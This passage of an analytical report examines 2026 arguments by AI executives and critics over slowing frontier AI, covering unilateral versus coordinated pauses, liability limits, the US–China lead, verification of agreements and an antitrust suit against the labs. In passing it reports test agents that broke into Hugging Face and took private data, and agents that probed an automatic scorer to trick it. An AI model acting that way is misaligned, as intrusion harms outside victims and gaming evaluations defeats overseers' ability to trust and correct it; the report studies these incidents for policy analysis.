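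Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) attributes almost identical remarks to an NBC News interview and adds that Zuckerberg thought companies could slow or pause their own development if they had safety concerns. He saw "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" and complained of "a lot of rhetoric that is filled with doom".

He took the same position in October, in an interview with the *Financial Times* around the release of Meta's Muse Wonder model. 凤凰网科技's *新模型提振信心* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that he said each lab is responsible for making its models safe, and that Meta sometimes slows its own AI work to make sure its products are safe. He preferred to think of AI as a technology that people can control with ordinary safeguards rather than as a being with a will of its own. He declined to give his "P(doom)", the probability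 he puts on AI causing a catastrophe.

Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated pause but accepts a unilateral one. Hassabis takes almost the opposite position. He would support a pause if the whole world joined, but thinks it would be no use for one company to stop alone. As stated, Zuckerberg's rule is more demanding, because if Meta found a serious fault in one of its models, it would have to take the time to fix it even if every rival kept going.

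The implied trigger is a problem that a company finds in its own system. This leaves out Amodei's main reason for slowing down, which is that AI as a whole may be improving faster than anyone can learn to control it. No lab would find that as an "issue" in a particular model, because each company could pass its own checks while new generations of models arrived faster and faster.

The trigger also depends on how hard a company looks for problems. Managers at OpenAI missed the significance of the early signs before the July attack, and Zuckerberg's rule would have given OpenAI no reason to stop until someone who could order a stop recognised the problem.

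### Huang's advice to "run as fast as they can"

Huang appeared on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Earlier in the same keynote, Amodei had compared AI companies to carmakers and argued that when a competitor has a safety incident, the responsible response is to examine your own record. Huang told the audience, "We don’t need any new laws. We don’t need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

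Huang said that a company should pause if it notices that a product isn't safe, and fix it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Otherwise, he said, companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice".

Huang is right that speed and safety can go together. An AI company that automates its safety tests can finish them sooner. But some checks take time however well a company does them. If a fault shows up only after an agent has worked on a task for a month, nobody can find it in a week. Huang's rule allows for this only if the company delays the product until the month is over.

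Amodei also suggested at Dreamforce that slowing down would cost less than people think. He said companies could still get more out of AI even if it stopped improving, because they were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value it could already provide. If he is right, Salesforce and its customers would have years of useful work to do with existing models, though Nvidia might still lose sales of the chips used to train better models.

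#### Huang on self-improvement

At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, Huang defended recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to restrict and Suleyman has warned against. 华尔街见闻 reports that he described it as reasonable engineering methods, such as letting a model reflect on its mistakes, build up skills and learn from synthetic data. He said a company could improve a model without fully retraining it, then use the accumulated experience to retrain it later. He thought people were using the term as a weapon to suggest that the technology would spiral out of control.

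His safeguard was that a company can do this work internally but has to evaluate and test the product before releasing it. This is a reasonable way to catch a product that has become worse, but it does not protect anyone from a model that causes damage while still inside the company. People worry about self-improvement partly because so much of it would happen there.

Huang also listed forecasts he considered wrong, including predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years and write 90% of code within six to twelve months. Such failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, because a forecast can be right about the direction even if its date is too early. For example, AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

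#### Did Huang change his mind?

At the same summit, Huang said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt they were out of control. He later told CBS News that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030 and that the industry should go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, calls this later advice the opposite of Huang's earlier advice.

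Dina probably overstates the change. At Dreamforce, Huang had supported speed except for unsafe products. He kept that exception on CBS, where he said that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. The remarks may also have been days, not weeks, apart, because at the summit he criticised a recent essay by Amodei, apparently the one of 12 September.

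Still, the trigger he described at the summit would cover an accident during testing, while the one about products might not, because a company can be "out of control" even if every product it sells is safe.

Huang's 0% is harder to defend. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a zero chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance, and 1% would be alarming. His figure also applies only up to 2030, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered the next decade. Even if Huang is right, most of the period that worries Hubinger comes after 2030.

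| Part of the statement | Zuckerberg | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company sees "issues" in its own work | A product is unsafe, or a company feels out of control |
| Action | Take the time needed, which can mean a pause | Pause and fix the problem |
| Scope | Development, though his main example is a delayed release | Mainly products |
| Who else must join | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who judges | The company | The company |
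| What ends the pause | The company thinks it can proceed safely | The company has made the product safe |

Both versions resemble the promise Lehane made for OpenAI on 9 September to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. But Lehane also wanted Congress to make safety requirements compulsory, while Huang wants no new laws.

#### Other executives

Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, interviewed both Amodei and Huang at Dreamforce. Afterwards he said that the labs can set their own pace and must be held accountable, Stanciuc reports. This is close to Zuckerberg's position but harder to reconcile with Huang's, unless existing law is already enough to hold a lab accountable for a new kind of accident.

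Some Silicon Valley figures close to the White House endorsed Zuckerberg's post, according to Kitson. Part of the opposition to pacing came from supporters of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Palihapitiya had accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI. Huang also has a direct interest in open models, because Nvidia develops them in five fields, including self-driving cars and biomedicine. The argument applies less to Meta than it once did, because its Muse Wonder model is closed.

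### Harm to people who are not customers

Users can punish a company only for harm that they notice and care about. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the July attack, so it could not punish OpenAI by canceling a subscription. Zuckerberg's first two premises don't apply to a victim like this, so his case depends on the third, liability.

Liability does give companies a reason to be careful, but it did not make Meta careful enough to avoid being accused of misleading consumers about the harm its social media could do to children and teenagers. In August 2026, long after the alleged harm began, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion, or roughly an eighth of its planned capital spending for the year, to settle these claims by dozens of state attorneys general.

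Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to train a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If a delay would remove the danger and cost the company $20 billion, the company would be worse off for delaying even though society would benefit.

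A company that thinks only of its own money will delay when the cost of the delay is less than *p* × min(*D*, *W*), where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *D* the damage and *W* what the company is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It does not arise when *D* is smaller than *W*, so liability could still deter an intrusion on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, if the victim can identify the culprit and prove its case. But Amodei and Hubinger are mainly worried about much larger disasters, the worst of which would leave no court to hear the claim.

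Zuckerberg's broader reply, in his August essay, is that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", and that everyone would have a superintelligent agent on their side. The July attack gives this some support, because Hugging Face was well defended, noticed the intrusion and disclosed it three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm.

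But by then the agents had already taken private data. A balance of power also depends on defence keeping up with attack. With some weapons, such as an engineered virus, one attacker can do enormous harm before millions of defenders can respond. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) objects that Zuckerberg would put "something like a machine god" in the pockets of good and evil people alike. He also points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power, which makes it an odd advocate for decentralisation.

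### Failures that appear before release

The July attack is a problem for both men's arguments because the model behind most of it was never going to be a product. No customer could have rejected it, and it would never have undergone Huang's test before release.

Zuckerberg could reply that his rule also covers training, since he wrote of the pace required to "train" models safely. Some evidence also supports his confidence in ordinary safeguards. OpenAI's later test suggested that the controls in its products would have made such attacks far rarer. On this reading, OpenAI needed to apply precautions it already had, and no other company needed to slow down.

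That explains what would have prevented the attack, but not why OpenAI failed to do it. OpenAI already had all the incentives on Zuckerberg's list. It had hundreds of millions of users to lose and could be sued. Yet its executives reportedly set aside employees' warnings about monitoring to keep to the release schedule. In that case, competition was the reason for taking the risk. This is the best evidence against Zuckerberg's argument, though it concerns one company, and the embarrassment may make others more careful.

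The market also rewards a model that only seems aligned as much as one that is, as long as users cannot tell them apart. Some agents in the July tests tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. A company that relied on customer satisfaction as its evidence of alignment would have a similar weakness, because a model could learn to please people without sharing their aims.

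### Who gains from a fast pace

Critics attribute these views to self-interest. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, treated Zuckerberg's post as part of an effort to stop anyone from obstructing Meta while it caught up. Huang has an even more obvious interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to train larger models. The cap on computing power that Amodei suggested in September would have limited Nvidia's market.

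However, it is hard to infer a leader's motive from the fact that his company is behind. Musk's critics thought he wanted a pause in 2023 because he was behind, and Zuckerberg's critics thought he opposed a slowdown in 2026 for the same reason. Both groups could be right, because the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have let a late starter gain ground, whereas a cap on computing power would hurt a company like Meta, which hoped to catch up by outspending its rivals.

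By October, Zuckerberg believed that Meta had reached the frontier, and he still rejected a coordinated slowdown. He told the *Financial Times* that the company's model development might now feel noticeably faster. So a wish to catch up cannot be his whole reason. He could now want to overtake the others, but he had written about the balance of power before Amodei proposed any slowdown, and what he wrote is consistent with what he has said since.

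An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain. Amodei has an interest too, because Anthropic is ahead and would benefit greatly from an agreement that kept companies in their present order. Zuckerberg and Huang have both answered their critics on the substance. Zuckerberg pointed to incentives, and Huang called the forecasts of doom unscientific. Both answers have gaps, regardless of what either man stands to gain.

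Meta's position matters more now that its models are competitive. Forlini compares a slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because if one company refuses to join, those that slowed down may feel forced to speed up again. Yank-Jacobs worries that Meta can now put this pressure on companies that try to be safer. Zuckerberg would presumably reply that he is not stopping anyone, because every lab has "the ability to take its own actions". Sacks made a similar argument when he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to start slowing down at once. Zuckerberg has a point, but he assumes that a lab that slows down will keep its customers, which other labs doubt partly because of companies like Meta.

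## Would slowing down help if rivals and China carried on?

Zuckerberg thinks a lab can slow down and keep its customers. Most of the other leaders doubt it, so they make at least part of their own restraint depend on what others do. They argue, much as Anthropic did when it withdrew its 2023 pledge, that if one company stops alone, the danger remains because its rivals carry on, and the company loses its influence over the technology.

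The first step is strongest for the largest dangers. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk depends mostly on the least careful developer. Leicht and Singer (2026) discuss this in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Leicht believes that the world faces "almost as much risk" as before if even one major developer refuses to join.

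But a company can remove its own share of the risk of smaller accidents without anyone's agreement. If OpenAI had stopped testing its agents in June, they would not have attacked Hugging Face in July, whatever Google and Anthropic were doing. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought.

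The second step of the argument depends on how long the company stops. A lab that shut down permanently would lose its influence, but few researchers or customers would leave because of a six-week pause. So the argument is a good reason not to shut down alone, but a fairly poor reason to refuse a short pause.

### Which others?

The leaders also disagree about who has to join them.

| Leader | Restraint that depends on others | Who has to join |
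|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A slower pace set by law | American frontier companies, through Congress |
| Amodei | A full pause | The whole world, including China |
| Altman and Brockman | Limits on how far AI exceeds human ability | The frontier labs |
| Hassabis | A pause near AGI | "Everyone" |
| Musk | Any slowdown | He has not said |
| Suleyman, Zuckerberg, Huang | None; a company should stop for its own unsafe systems | Nobody |

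Congress could require a slowdown with one law if only American companies had to take part, but if China has to join too, American companies and the Chinese government could each wait for the other to slow down first.

### The argument from the lead

In his September essay, Amodei took a position between those two. Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?* as the view that democracies can slow AI down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would put the whole world in grave danger. He expects those projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If nothing went wrong, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

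A leader that is three months ahead and slows to half speed loses half a month of its lead every month if its rival keeps its speed. The lead then lasts six months. At four-fifths speed, the leader loses a fifth of a month every month, and the lead lasts fifteen months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months if the leader runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed.

Both plans delay the leader's models by three months. The leader makes three months' progress in six months at half speed, and twelve months' progress in fifteen months at four-fifths speed. The second plan gives safety researchers more time before the rival catches up, though the models they are studying get stronger in the meantime.

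So a three-month lead allows a three-month delay, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build later ones is closer to what such a lead could cover. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of this wait. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, which a three-month lead would cover, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, which it would not. These medians are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement.

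### When the rival learns from the leader

Whether slowing down would help depends partly on whether the rival gets some of its progress from the leader's models. Shortly before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models by training on the outputs of Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

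Suppose half of the rival's progress comes from copying. When the leader drops to half speed, the rival has half as much new material to copy, so it slows to three-quarters of its old speed. The lead now shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and lasts a year.

| Leader's speed | Lead lasts, if the rival copies nothing | Lead lasts, if half the rival's progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 6 months |
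| Half | 6 months | 12 months |
| Four-fifths | 15 months | 30 months |

If a fraction *c* of the rival's progress is copied from the leader, the total time the leader can delay without being overtaken rises from its lead, *L*, to *L* / (1 − *c*). A rival that copied everything could never overtake. For a three-month lead to allow a year's delay, three-quarters of the rival's progress would have to come from copying. With a six-month lead, half would be enough.

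This is too favorable to the leader in one way, because a rival that has nearly caught up has less to copy and must rely more on its own research. A rival could also steal a model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by distilling or stealing models, and thinks a slower pace would give the labs time to improve their security. If so, slowing down might preserve more of the lead than racing would.

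Copying also weakens the case for racing. If Chinese developers learn from whatever American companies release, they soon gain part of every American advance, so moving faster adds less to the American lead than it seems to.

### How long is the lead?

Estimates from late 2026 of how far open-weight or Chinese models trail the leading ones range from about three to nine months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December. He found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November, Dan Wang estimated that American labs led Chinese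 ones by six to nine months.

These figures can all be right, because Raschka averaged over many abilities while Epoch AI looked at one. General scores could make a follower look closer to the leader than it is, since developers can train for well-known benchmarks and distillation probably copies short answers better than the persistence an agent needs to break into a network. Raschka also compared only models that the public can use. American companies have stronger models that they keep private, and Chinese companies may too.

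How soon rivals would catch up depends heavily on which estimate of the lead is right. If they kept their pace while the leader slowed to half speed, a three-month lead would be gone in six months and a nine-month lead in eighteen.

The United States is in a more comfortable position on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of Musk's Colossus 2. A comparison of two sites is a poor guide to national totals, but Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much capacity as China overall, and Parrack estimates about nine times.

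Parrack considers this the real American advantage. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. The difference in speed is smaller than the difference in computing power because not all research can happen in parallel. If those figures are right, the American lab could run at just over half speed without falling behind, and the worked example above is too pessimistic because it assumes both sides normally move equally fast.

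If American labs do research almost twice as fast, though, their lead should be growing quickly. It is still a matter of months, which suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the difference by copying, or that they use their chips better. Copying would favour a slowdown, while better use of chips would make the American advantage in chips less reassuring.

Parrack adds that the United States could use its spare capacity to run AI instead of improving it. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else, including defence. The extra capacity would help if the two countries' models were about equally good. It would help less if one side had a model that found security holes the other side's models missed, however many copies were running.

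Bauschard asks what a "lead in AI" means, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by allowing an attack on infrastructure that the victim's systems can't detect or repair. This is a fair objection to treating every month's lead on a benchmark as a month's lead in military power. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey China while warning that it may escape everyone else's control. That is less fair, because Amodei considered both possibilities.

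### A ladder of agreements with China

If an agreement slowed China too, the lead over China would no longer limit how much developers could slow down. ABC News reported that Amodei describes several levels of agreement, from the most feasible to the hardest.

The most feasible agreement is a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or helping users to make them. Each country could check part of this by asking the other's public models for such help. Secret military work would be much harder to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale for years. Still, neither government wants terrorists to have a model that helps them, so both have a reason to stop their models from giving such help even when nobody is checking.

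Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. Inspectors would need access to each finished model, and both governments would have to accept the tests. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so Americans can already examine those after release. Chinese inspectors would need permission to examine the weights of Claude or GPT. The tests would also miss any model that a company didn't plan to release.

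A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder. Amodei thinks that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that this could make AI much safer. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

The comparison is imperfect because a speed limit would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, and a few hidden ones make little difference between countries that have thousands. To enforce a speed limit, they would have to know what a data centre is computing, because the same chips can switch between answering customers' questions and running research experiments. Hidden violations would also add up, since a country that secretly kept going at full speed while the other ran at half speed would gain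 three months on it every six months. Singer warns that the science of verification is in its infancy and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

A worldwide pause would be the most demanding agreement. Amodei said in December that he would support one but thought it extremely unlikely. Anthropic raised the idea in June, using the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reported.

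Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an agreement of roughly this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI applications. Scale may be easier to check than speed because the largest training runs need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide, though research is much easier to hide.

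Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the order of events. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

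A unilateral pause would be a more believable signal than an essay because it would require a sacrifice. But the talks would have to finish before the lead ran out. A three-month lead would give negotiators three months, provided rivals copied nothing, and arms-control treaties have usually taken years.

### What Chinese officials and executives have said

Beijing's first response to Amodei was hostile. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The day before, the state-run newspaper *Global Times* had called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It published two more attacks that week. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China.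 Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributed the companies' calls for a slowdown to a desire for market dominance and pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power and new models.

State media have an obvious reason to take this line, but Amodei gave them support for it by asking the United States, in his essay, to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By his argument the restrictions make sense, because a longer lead allows a longer delay, but they also make an agreement harder to reach. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power. Bauschard fears worse, citing a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American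 companies were close to AGI.

Among Chinese executives, Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, came closest to taking a position on slowing down. He said in September that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks that American labs report, and Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that he therefore wanted them to build faster. Huawei makes AI chips, so Xu gains from a fast pace much as Huang does. He may still be right that Chinese labs can't yet perceive these risks, since a developer whose models can't yet break out of a test environment won't have seen one do it.

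No head of a Chinese AI company appears to have said publicly under what condition the company would pause. Xu's reasoning could imply one, because Chinese labs would have less excuse to hurry once they saw the same dangers in their own models. Singer attributes Beijing's reaction to geopolitics and likewise thinks its position may well change when Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk themselves. This prediction may be tested soon. If Chinese companies are three to nine months behind, their models should reach the level of those in the July attack between October 2026 and April 2027, or somewhat later, since OpenAI's model was unreleased.

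There are some signs that China is taking AI risk more seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for China to speed up building a system for managing AI security risks. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to claim that China's leaders regard the danger as an American invention, but it doesn't commit China to slowing down.

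Other advisers took the opposite view on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national AI advisory committee. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), he wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) covers similar remarks, though the "leaders" in its headline are experts who do not speak for the government.

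The two governments have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is more modest than any level of Amodei's ladder. The White House took steps to set it up around Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, and Amodei applauded the move in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline won't slow anyone down, but it could matter a good deal if runaway agents from an American lab broke into a Chinese company, because Beijing might otherwise take the intrusion for an attack by the US government. It works only if each side is willing to admit its own accidents quickly. Hugging Face spent several days not knowing who had attacked it, even though the culprit was another American company.

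### Sacks's dare

David Sacks rejected the idea that American companies had to wait for anyone. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still chairs the president's council of science advisers. On 12 September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, sets out his objections to what they wanted in return:

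- They should stop pretending that the government has to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".
- They should stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. He thought that liability and market pressure already disciplined them.
- METR, whose staff Amodei had suggested as embedded evaluators, might not be independent.

In an interview with CBS News, he also said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

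His second objection doesn't fit Amodei's later proposal very well, because Amodei wanted companies that obeyed the new law to remain liable in court. The dare is harder to answer, because Amodei's own argument implies that the United States can slow down by as much as its lead without asking China for anything. Competition with China therefore doesn't justify refusing a delay of a few weeks.

Sacks's dare is odd coming from an adviser to Trump. The day after Sacks's post, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and two days later the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. If they are right, Sacks was inviting the two leading American developers to give up that edge. He may have thought the danger exaggerated and expected them to decline.

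The companies' best reply is that the United States may be three to nine months ahead of China, but any lead Anthropic or OpenAI has over the other, or over Google, is probably much smaller. If only one company slowed down, it could fall behind the others within weeks, long before any Chinese developer caught up. The companies would have to slow down together to use the whole American lead.

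## May rivals agree to slow down, and what have they signed?

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the familiar example, but customers also lose when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. If every bakery in a town agreed not to improve its bread for a year, customers would keep paying the same price, and no bakery would risk losing them to a competitor with better bread.

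A company can slow down on its own for almost any reason, but legal problems arise when it agrees with a rival to slow down.

### Why a good motive may not be enough

Courts treat price-fixing as illegal whatever the reasons for it. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. A judge would first have to decide which approach applies to an agreement on the pace of AI development.

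The closest precedents come from the car industry. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Holding back a technology that protects the public, as the carmakers did, is morally very different from holding back one considered dangerous, as the AI leaders want to do, but the legal question in both cases is whether rivals agreed on how fast to improve.

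The Supreme Court has also rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. A society of professional engineers had barred its members from competing on price, on the grounds that low bids lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and left any exception to Congress. Amodei's case for coordination resembles the engineers' argument, since he thinks competition makes AI companies hurry. The companies could reply that shared safety rules make their products better, an argument courts are more willing to consider.

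Some forms of cooperation are much safer than others. The ratings below are rough, because a great deal depends on the details.

| What rivals do together | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a law or an exemption | Very low | Courts protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition |
| Warn each other about attacks and accidents | Low | It protects customers and need not reveal prices or product plans |
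| Write technical safety standards | Fairly low | Standards are usually lawful if the process is open and the reasons are technical |
| Agree not to train a model until it passes a shared test | Higher | The test can work as a limit on output |
| Agree on a top speed or a level of capability nobody may exceed | Highest | The agreement directly limits how well they compete |

A shared standard can turn into an agreement on pace. Suppose the companies write a test to show that a model can't break out of its sandbox, and each continues training only once its model passes. A company with good safeguards might need only a week to pass. But if the companies chose the test because they knew that no model could pass it for a year, a court could reasonably treat the standard as an agreement to stop for a year.

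### The complaint of 18 September

Six days after the leaders endorsed pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs make a single claim under Section 1. They want a court order against the alleged agreement and triple damages, which US antitrust law allows, and they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

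They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies of Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptances. In their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They quote Amodei's remark that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which he meant as reassurance and which an antitrust lawyer would take as a description of a cartel. They also cite:

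- the employees' July statement;
- a working group of company representatives, which they say has met regularly since July;
- a remark by Lehane on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They try to prove intent from what the leaders wrote about the law. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman then said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs argue that the companies therefore knew the risk and went ahead without a waiver. This argument is unfair to Amodei, because asking for permission is poor evidence of a plot. Altman's remark helps the plaintiffs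 more, although its value as evidence depends on what he meant to begin without an exemption.

#### Did they agree to anything?

The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that there was an agreement. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" does not commit him to any speed, and SpaceXAI was not one of the three companies that Lehane described as working together. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and he no longer ran Google's model development. The three companies may have spent those weeks on safety standards, which would be much easier to defend than a limit on pace.

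The September statements were vague, which made them weak promises but is now the companies' best defence. To win on this point, the companies would have to persuade a judge that they promised each other nothing, while telling the public that they are serious about slowing down.

Still, a public offer can get a company into trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon booklets, because its chief executive had told its only major rival, on a call with investors, how they could end a price war. The commission did not have to prove an agreement. Private plaintiffs cannot use the same law, so the precedent does not help the four subscribers, but it might make an executive hesitate to publish a target speed.

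#### What a slower model costs a subscriber

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for access to the best models and for continued improvements, and get less for their money if those improvements come more slowly. They call this loss a quality-adjusted overcharge, although the companies have not raised prices as part of the alleged agreement.

If a subscription costs $20 a month and an agreed slowdown makes the service worth 10% less than competition would have made it, the overcharge is $2 a month, or $24 a year. Triple damages raise that to $72, or $720 million for ten million subscribers. But somebody has to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, which no outsider can observe. The plaintiffs also concede that the slowdown has not yet affected the products, because models take months to develop.

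The plaintiffs would have to leave out any delay that a company chose by itself. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they accept that a company may slow down for safety, and they do not object to asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The four companies did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

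By 3 October the companies had received the complaint but not answered it in court. Their answers were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. No judge had yet assessed the claims or allowed the four to represent other subscribers, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

#### Why Zuckerberg sounds like the plaintiffs

Three days before the lawsuit, Zuckerberg had argued that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to go only as fast as is safe. The plaintiffs say that antitrust law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Constantin pointed out that the two positions closely match, and that neither Meta nor Microsoft is a defendant. Both Zuckerberg and the plaintiffs want each company to answer for its own models, and neither objects to a company delaying a model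 on its own, as Meta did with Muse. Refusing to coordinate was also legally safer, whatever Zuckerberg's reasons for it.

The plaintiffs and Zuckerberg have very different fears, though. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements controlled its safety, which is the kind of talk Zuckerberg complains about. The plaintiffs' legal argument doesn't depend on Zuckerberg's faith in the market. Even if competition makes companies careless, the plaintiffs can argue that lawmakers have to fix this and that companies may not do it privately.

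### Does the government have to act first?

Amodei thought that the government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, and that some of those talks would need a waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". These positions are compatible, because Amodei was asking for legal protection for rivals who talk to each other, while a company can do much of the work Altman described alone, such as letting in outside evaluators.

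The difference became more important in November, when OpenAI proposed that the frontier labs agree to limit how capable their models become. Such an agreement would be closer to what the plaintiffs allege than anything the leaders wrote on 12 September. OpenAI could adopt and publish a limit alone without much antitrust risk, but if the labs agreed on one privately, they would need the exemption that Altman had been willing to do without.

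Hassabis's plan for a standards body would also need more government involvement than a purely private group would have. His model, FINRA, can set rules for competing stockbrokers largely because a federal agency supervises it under powers that Congress granted. A body that coordinated a slowdown without similar supervision would face much more legal risk. Pichai argued in 2023 that a pause requires governments, and this legal risk supports his argument better than the competitive reasons he gave. Zuckerberg and Huang reject coordination, so its legality has little bearing on their positions.

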